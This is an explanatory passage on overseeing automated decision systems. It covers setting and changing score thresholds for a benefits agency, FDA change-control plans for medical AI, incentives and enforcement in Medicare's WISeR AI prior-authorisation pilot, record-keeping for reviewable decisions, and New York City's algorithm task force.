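A single threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups. Suppose 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 applicants are seasonal workers, and 7,000 of those are eligible. The system rejects 2,000 seasonal workers and 8,000 other applicants, and 9% of the rejections in each group are wrong. It therefore wrongly rejects 180 of the 7,000 eligible seasonal workers, or 2.6%, and 720 of the 75,500 other eligible applicants, or about 1%.

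People who favour one threshold reply that the system treats equal risks equally. If the scores are accurate, 0.92 means the same for a seasonal worker as for anyone else. Lowering seasonal workers' wrong-rejection rate to that of other applicants would mean preventing about 113 wrong rejections. At most one in ten people who score 0.90 or more is eligible, so caseworkers would have to review at least 1,130 more seasonal workers' files. That is ten or more reviews for each wrong rejection prevented, and the agency treats one wrong rejection as equivalent to ten reviews. The extra work would be worthwhile only if wrongly rejecting a seasonal worker counted for more than wrongly rejecting someone else.

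People who favour several thresholds may accept this. Seasonal workers are a tenth of applicants but receive a fifth of the wrong rejections, and they may have few savings. A higher rejection threshold for them also has fewer drawbacks in a system that can defer, because their files would go to caseworkers. A system that could only approve or reject would have to approve people with an estimated 90% chance of being ineligible.

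The two sides should find it easier to agree when the scores are wrong. If wage records for seasonal workers are so patchy that a score of 0.90 means only an 80% chance of ineligibility, a single threshold applies a lower standard of proof to them than to other people. Engineers should correct the scores, and the agency can use a higher threshold for seasonal workers until they do. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that researchers have shown that Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates are badly off, and have proposed several thresholds as a remedy. Those thresholds apply to the possible answers and not to demographic groups, so this work supports allowing for bad estimates but does not settle the argument about fairness.

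A good compromise in many cases is to vary the threshold with the harm. The agency could require a score of 0.95 before it automatically rejects any household with no other income, whether or not its work is seasonal. This would protect the people with the most to lose without grouping them by occupation. Separate thresholds for race or sex may also be unlawful, because discrimination law often forbids treating individuals differently on those grounds, even to reduce a disparity.

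### Making a change that can be undone

Whoever chooses a threshold, the committee can require the same steps each time it changes:

1. The proposer writes down the new value, the reason, the expected effect on each outcome and the result that would count as failure.
2. Staff apply it to past cases and list every case whose outcome would change.
3. The system runs the new threshold silently on live cases, recording what it would have done while the old threshold still applies.
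4. Someone other than the proposer approves or refuses the change.
5. The operator keeps a dated record of both values, the evidence and the approver.
6. After a set period, the committee checks a new audit sample.
7. The operator keeps the old setting ready, restores it if the change fails, and reopens the cases that the change affected.

Past cases are most useful when the proposal would loosen a threshold. Caseworkers have already decided the files that scored between 0.05 and 0.10, so the agency can count how many were ineligible. It can then run a silent trial to check whether recent cases look the same.

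A large American hospital system used silent trials to tune an alert about risky prescriptions for opioids and sedatives. The alert interrupts prescribers, who can cancel the prescription or go ahead. In *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016) describe how an expert panel that included doctors, administrators and technical staff chose five triggers for the alert. The software then ran for a month without showing anyone an alert.

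One trigger was an existing prescription with more than 30% of its supply remaining. It appeared in about 17% of prescriptions, many of them ordinary refills at scheduled appointments, so the panel raised the threshold to 50%. Another trigger was three or more emergency or urgent-care visits with opioid treatment in 30 days. It appeared in only 1.58% of prescriptions, and the panel lowered the threshold to two visits. After a second silent month, the rates were 13.5% and 1.96%, and the looser visit rule had identified more than 200 additional patients.

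The panel evidently learned something before any prescriber had to put up with a bad alert. But it had set no target in advance, so no result could have counted as a failure, and the trial measured how often the triggers appeared, not whether the flagged patients misused their drugs. Seymour and colleagues also give conflicting overall figures for the share of prescribing visits that would have set off an alert, about 22% in some parts of the paper and 5.97% in another. The higher rate would be a much heavier burden. They list no patients among the panel members, though some patients would have had views on which refills look suspicious.

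### Fixed rules and adjustable settings

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter division of authority for software that coordinates hospital care, such as finding a nursing-home place for a patient who is ready to leave. Some rules are fixed everywhere. The software must check every action before taking it, never treat unresolved uncertainty as approval, and record every verdict. Local staff can adjust confidence cut-offs and time limits, but only within declared ranges and with the approval of a safety and operations board.

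To set a cut-off, staff start with a cautious default, such as 0.9, and run the system without acting on its decisions. Clinicians who did not design the process then judge a sample weighted towards cases near the cut-off. Staff also test each change on stored cases. Someone must review any case the change would newly block, and a named person must approve any it would newly allow. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lacks a similar protection.

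A board could still relax the system by reclassifying a task as lower-risk, since lower-risk tasks get looser cut-offs. Wu and colleagues have not used ClinGuard in live care. In their bench tests, no proposed action was approved, partly because the test records lacked required forms, so the tests can't show whether the cut-offs let the right actions through.

### Approving future changes in advance

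The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can submit a plan before the device goes on sale that describes the intended changes, their risks and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

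One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to produce fewer false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original. If the new version can also predict instability in advance, the manufacturer needs new authorisation before advertising that ability. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the FDA recommends that manufacturers record, but not implement, a change that fails its tests. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally, according to Brown and Szewczyk's summary of the August 2025 version, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

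Such plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The plans also cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a serious limit for innovative products.

One of these plans has already produced an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, against 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, against 86.6%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet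 the original device's targets, which were to detect more than 30% of cases and correctly clear more than 80% of other patients, and be less than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on each measure. These requirements are generous, since a version that detected only 32% of cases could have met both with a large enough test. Some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

Small permitted losses can add up if each version is compared only with the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Comparing every version with the original, as Fibresolve's plan did, prevents this accumulation. But a bad version can still pass by chance if the manufacturer tests enough of them. Deng's procedure, with its many cut-offs, has the same problem.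 In simulations by Feng and colleagues, simple approval policies regularly let performance deteriorate, while policies that limited errors over the whole series of tests reduced the problem and still approved most useful changes.

Small changes to a threshold can also add up. If the agency raised its approval threshold by 0.01 each quarter, the threshold would reach 0.09 within a year, and audits of 400 approvals would probably miss the effect of every increase. The committee should compare each proposed threshold with the last one it justified from costs, not just with last quarter's.

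### Reacting to random variation

Frequent changes can do harm even when they go in both directions. The quality control expert W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's version, someone drops marbles through the funnel towards a target on a sheet of paper. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still. Moving the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss increases the variance, as Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*.

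If one drop misses by a random amount e₁, the correction shifts the funnel by −e₁. The next drop has its own random error, e₂, so it misses by e₂ − e₁. That miss combines two independent errors instead of one, so its variance doubles.

The agency's committee could easily make the same mistake. If the true share of wrong rejections stays at 9%, an audit of 200 rejections will usually find a rate between 5% and 13%. Suppose one audit shows 12%, and the committee tightens the threshold to cut the rate by three points. The true rate falls to 6%, and caseworkers receive extra files even though the error rate had not risen. The next audit shows 7%, and the committee loosens the threshold again. If it kept correcting every result in full, the true rate would swing between about 5% and 13% instead of staying at 9%.

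A control chart helps prevent this by marking the range that ordinary variation would produce. For the agency, the usual limits of three standard errors would be about 3% and 15%. According to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, such charts help hospital managers avoid overreacting, and they were associated with fewer bad surgical outcomes in a randomised trial.

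A chart based on 200 files is slow to detect real trouble, though. If the true error rate rose from 9% to 12%, fewer than one quarterly result in ten would cross the upper limit. The committee therefore did not overreact in April, because successful appeals had led it to a specific cause, the new wage reports.

A stable error rate may still be unacceptable. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* quotes Deming's observation that a stable process can turn out mistakes. If 9% is too high, the agency needs better data or a permanently higher threshold, which it won't get by reacting to each quarter's result.

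The committee can therefore review the evidence every quarter but change a threshold perhaps once a year. It should act sooner if it finds a specific fault, if the chart shows a clear signal, or if the law or the costs change. An automatic procedure like Deng's can adjust its thresholds daily because it allows in advance for drift and repeated testing. When the committee makes the system more cautious in an emergency, it should set a date to review that change, or the queue could grow with every scare.

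### When the public should have a say first

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds the public. It exempts internal procedures and benefit programmes, although other laws may still require consultation. The reason for consulting people applies whether or not the law requires it. A threshold that only decides which files caseworkers read first is close to an internal procedure, but one that triggers rejection letters sets a standard of proof. If that threshold is 90%, for example, the agency refuses anyone it considers at least 90% likely to be ineligible.

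Consulting the public over every adjustment would take months and leave known faults in place. The agency could instead consult once on the relative weight of errors and reviews and on a range for each threshold, then let the committee choose values within that range. A range of 0.90 to 0.98 for rejections would let the committee treat a wrong rejection as equivalent to 10 to 50 reviews. If publishing exact approval scores would help fraudsters, the agency could publish the expected number of errors and show the scores only to the committee.

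The range has to be narrow enough to limit what the agency can do. The EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, it does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A range of 0.50 to 0.99 would let the agency reject people when the decision was almost as likely to be wrong as right. If the agency wanted to reject applicants at 0.85, start cutting off existing payments automatically or set a separate threshold for one group, it would have to consult the public again.

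## What makes an operator act on an overseer's findings

The benefits agency could promise to keep its rejection threshold between 0.90 and 0.98 and then run the system at 0.85. The committee would discover this only if it could see the agency's records. Even then, the agency might keep the threshold at 0.85 unless it gained something by complying or lost something by refusing.

The terms of Medicare's WISeR pilot cover access to records, incentives and penalties, so it is a good place to study all three together. Private contractors in the pilot use AI to review requests for treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays and oversees them. Within three months of the launch, CMS had challenged four of the six contractors.

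### How the pilot reviews a request

WISeR began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Each state has one contractor. The program covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays.

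According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the contractor uses software and clinical staff to compare each request with Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Before the contractor denies a request, a clinician must review it and confirm that it fails the criteria. The guide doesn't require this for approvals. In the benefits agency's terms, the software may approve a case but must defer any case it would reject.

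Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, a page for doctors in Washington, states that a board-certified physician reviews every denial. This protects patients only if the physician is willing to disagree with the software, and Green's evidence that people defer to automated advice is a reason to doubt this. The physician also works for a company that earns money when it denies a request. CMS could test the safeguard by counting how often physicians overrule a proposed denial, and by having outside clinicians decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the proposal.

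### What a denial is worth

CMS pays contractors a share of the spending that their denials avert. For a denied advance request, the formula is:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending on that service in the area. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and it removes savings Medicare was already making. If the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10%, the contractor earns $900 for a denial and nothing for an approval.

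The quality multiplier reflects measures such as accuracy and speed. A contractor with at least 85% of the available points receives the full payment, one with 60–84% receives 95% of it, and one with less than 60% receives 90%. The worst score therefore reduces a $900 payment by $90. A contractor with 1,000 paid denials could make up for that reduction by issuing about 111 more.

If an appeal succeeds, the contractor loses the whole payment, but apart from the cost of the paperwork, that leaves it in the same position as if it had approved the request. No one can appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment, submitted a claim and had Medicare deny it, so there can be no appeal when a patient goes without the treatment.

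Doctors can also resubmit a denied request as often as they like, and the contractor loses its payment if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a reason to get the first decision right, since the contractor bears the cost of every resubmission and receives at most one payment per patient for each service. That should deter careless denials when doctors persist, but the contractor keeps the $900 if they give up. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only about one denial in nine.

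A penalty would have to be much larger to make wrong denials unprofitable. Suppose doctors get one in ten wrong denials reversed, so the contractor expects to keep $810 from each. If auditors reread 5% of denials, the fine for each wrong denial the auditors found would have to exceed $16,200 ($810 ÷ 0.05). CMS could instead pay the same fee for every review, whatever the outcome. It already pays the regional contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims according to the cost of their reviews. A flat fee would also remove the reward for finding waste, so auditors would have to look for wrong approvals too.

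### Four letters in three months

CMS's letters to the contractors and two of the replies became public in October. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes them.

| Date | Contractor | Problem CMS raised | Written reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
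| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after CMS had extended the deadline to 5 February | None released |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No determination letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines as of 28 February |
| 17 March | Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

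CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed the new deadlines.

Most of these failures were easy to detect, for example by checking the date on a letter or whether a portal opened. CMS also received status reports from the regional contractors that listed the number of requests and the response times. In the case of Virtix, doctors had complained. The Virtix letter is the only one of the four in which Hanson describes CMS questioning the denials themselves.

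About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would go live incomplete and without full testing. Because CMS would not delay the start, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found this exchange in the released records. The plan would have protected patients from wrong denials but made the review pointless for a time. An overseer that has already fixed the launch date has less reason to act on such a warning.

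### What happened after the letters

The contractors' replies suggest that operators can fix a backlog quickly when a paying customer complains. A day after CMS wrote to it, Zyter claimed to be on schedule. But these are the contractors' own accounts. Zyter's assurance that the trouble "did not affect the clinical review process" also does not help a patient who never received the decision.

Ohio provides some evidence about the threat to withhold money. An April status report still described unfinished features. In the middle of the year, Innovaccer told doctors in slides published by the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it had launched its portal. It was receiving 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, 70% of them about the status of a request. The threat may have hastened the launch, or Innovaccer may simply have opened the portal when it was ready.

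CMS required a corrective-action plan from Virtix too. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, attributes the order to missed 72-hour deadlines. The March letter had also raised the more serious matter of which requests Virtix was denying. A missed deadline is much easier to prove than a wrong denial, so an overseer that relies on deadlines may get a contractor to decide on time without changing which requests it denies.

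CMS can also terminate a contractor for poor performance, including inaccurate decisions. It can do so more easily than the benefits agency, which depends on its system. Until January, Medicare paid for most of these services without advance approval, and it could do so again in one state while CMS found a replacement. But CMS would lose the expected savings and would have to admit that part of its pilot had failed.

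### Denials without a rate

According to EFF, two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. EFF does not give the number of requests they received, so readers cannot calculate their combined denial rate. It would be over 50% if they received 40,000 requests, but over 10% if they received 200,000. EFF also reports that Virtix denied more requests than it approved.

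That is far above the 7.7% in Medicare Advantage, but the two figures are not comparable. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a higher rate might be justified. If the counts include resubmissions, one patient's request could also appear several times. To judge Virtix, CMS would need to audit a random sample of its denials.

In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter in which members of Congress asked for the missing figures, namely the number and percentage of requests approved, denied and dismissed in each state, and the appeal and overturn rates. They also asked when CMS would publish its first audit and questioned how it measured delay. The agency had told them that contractors took one to about three days, but that seemed to leave out the wait for a tracking number, which a doctor needs before submitting the claim. CMS's guide allows 24 to 36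 hours just to create the number.

CMS's answer was more reassuring than the internal status reports, which showed that contractors had missed the 72-hour deadline on a significant number of requests and that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. A committee should measure response time from when the applicant applies to when they receive a decision they can use.

### What the records leave open about harm

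The letters do not follow individual patients or establish that anyone lost treatment they needed. However, an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures patients used to receive in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to win approval. Sen. Cantwell's office blamed some of the delay on Virtix's portal, where only the employee who had submitted a request could see updates on it, so colleagues could not check if that person was on holiday.

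Doctors in Ohio used a feedback form to describe patients crying in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. These doctors also lose income when the pilot delays a procedure.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises a *JAMA* study that compared treatment in the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% over the first six months, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop. The fall in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

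The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting them, and an audit of denials would miss those doctors' patients. CMS would need to follow patients who might have had the treatment in previous years, whether or not anyone requested it for them.

### How outsiders got the records

EFF sued CMS for records under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* on 27 October, almost nine months after CMS had written to Genzeon about the 459 cases. By then a patient in New Jersey could have waited, given up and found another treatment without learning that the delay was part of a backlog.

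CMS evidently had enough access to detect these problems, but the public had very little. If CMS had published the letters when it sent them, doctors could have checked whether the promised repairs had happened, and Congress could have seen the problems before it voted on the pilot.

In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that CMS's notice launching WISeR was legally a rule, which the government should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but the new companies' decisions bind them. The GAO reasoned that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to those companies and could change which claims Medicare pays.

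The finding did not stop the pilot. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate defeated an attempt to repeal it in a party-line vote on 16 July. A House committee had approved a ban on funding in June, but that bill stalled. The pilot was still in force at the start of December 2026, under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Congress may still stop the pilot, which the GAO could not do.

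### Which records make a decision reviewable

Access helps an overseer little if the operator never recorded the information the overseer needs. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on English administrative law, under which courts review how an official reached a decision as well as the result. It likewise treats an automated decision as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues through the decision's consequences. To make that process reviewable, the operator has to record what people did at each stage as well as what the software did.

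They contrast this with explanations of a model's output, which can miss faults that lie elsewhere. An accurate explanation of why the benefits agency's model gave a family a score of 0.99 would not reveal that staff had approved the record-merging software without testing it. The table applies their stages to the agency.

| Stage | What the agency should record | What the committee could check |
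| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Legal basis, purpose, contract and payment terms | Whether the supplier profits from rejections |
| Design and testing | Data sources, test results, known faults and who accepted them | Whether managers launched despite a warning |
| Each decision | Evidence used, software version, score, thresholds in force, outcome and reason | Whether a reviewer would decide the same way |
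| Human review | What the reviewer saw, when they decided and whether they changed the outcome | Whether the review is a formality |
| Consequences | Date the letter went out, complaints, appeals and reversals | How long people waited and what went wrong |
| Investigation | The committee's finding, the agency's answer and the date of any repair | Whether anything changed |

The records have to date from the time of the decision. If the agency stores only its current threshold, nobody can later establish that the threshold was 0.85 in March. The agency also has to keep the applicant's data as it was when the decision was made, because the data may change after a rejection.

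WISeR requires some of these records. A denial letter must include a detailed explanation, and after reviewing a claim, the contractor must send its medical review log to the regional contractor for audit. But the guide doesn't list the software's recommendation among the letter's required contents. A doctor who reads the letter can't tell whether the clinician decided independently or accepted that recommendation.

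Cobbe and colleagues think that many organisations fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter. They also warn against recording and disclosing everything. An operator can overwhelm a committee with files, deliberately or by accident, and the files may expose applicants' private lives. Partial records can also mislead by making a fault seem to lie in the one stage that somebody documented. The committee should therefore tell the agency which questions it needs to answer, and test the records by trying to reconstruct a few old decisions from start to finish.

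### New York City's search for its own algorithms

CMS knew which six companies it was overseeing, but the law that created New York City's task force on automated decision systems did not make agencies disclose proprietary information. The city set up the task force in 2018 to recommend how to manage these systems, including how people could get an explanation of a decision and what should happen if a system harmed them. Its members included city officials, academics and advocates.

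In April 2019, two academics on the task force, Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, complained to the City Council that the city had not given it the information it needed about the systems in use. Members had also spent months discussing what counted as an automated decision system. The task force's report that November offered general recommendations and no list of the city's systems. The task force could not have drawn an audit sample or questioned a threshold, because it did not know where the city was using automated decisions.

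The same month, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer to develop policies and help agencies follow them. The city's new Office of Technology and Innovation took over that work in 2022. A city law passed that year requires agencies to report annually on the algorithmic tools they use, including each tool's purpose and any vendor's involvement. These reports give outsiders the starting point that the task force lacked, but state auditors concluded in 2023 that the city still had no effective framework for governing AI.

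An annual list also depends on agencies recognising their own tools and admitting to them. A city could check the list against purchasing records, which agencies have a stronger reason to keep accurate. It could also refuse to pay a vendor's invoice until the system appeared on the list. This would give vendors a reason to make sure agencies reported their systems, though it would miss software that staff had built themselves.
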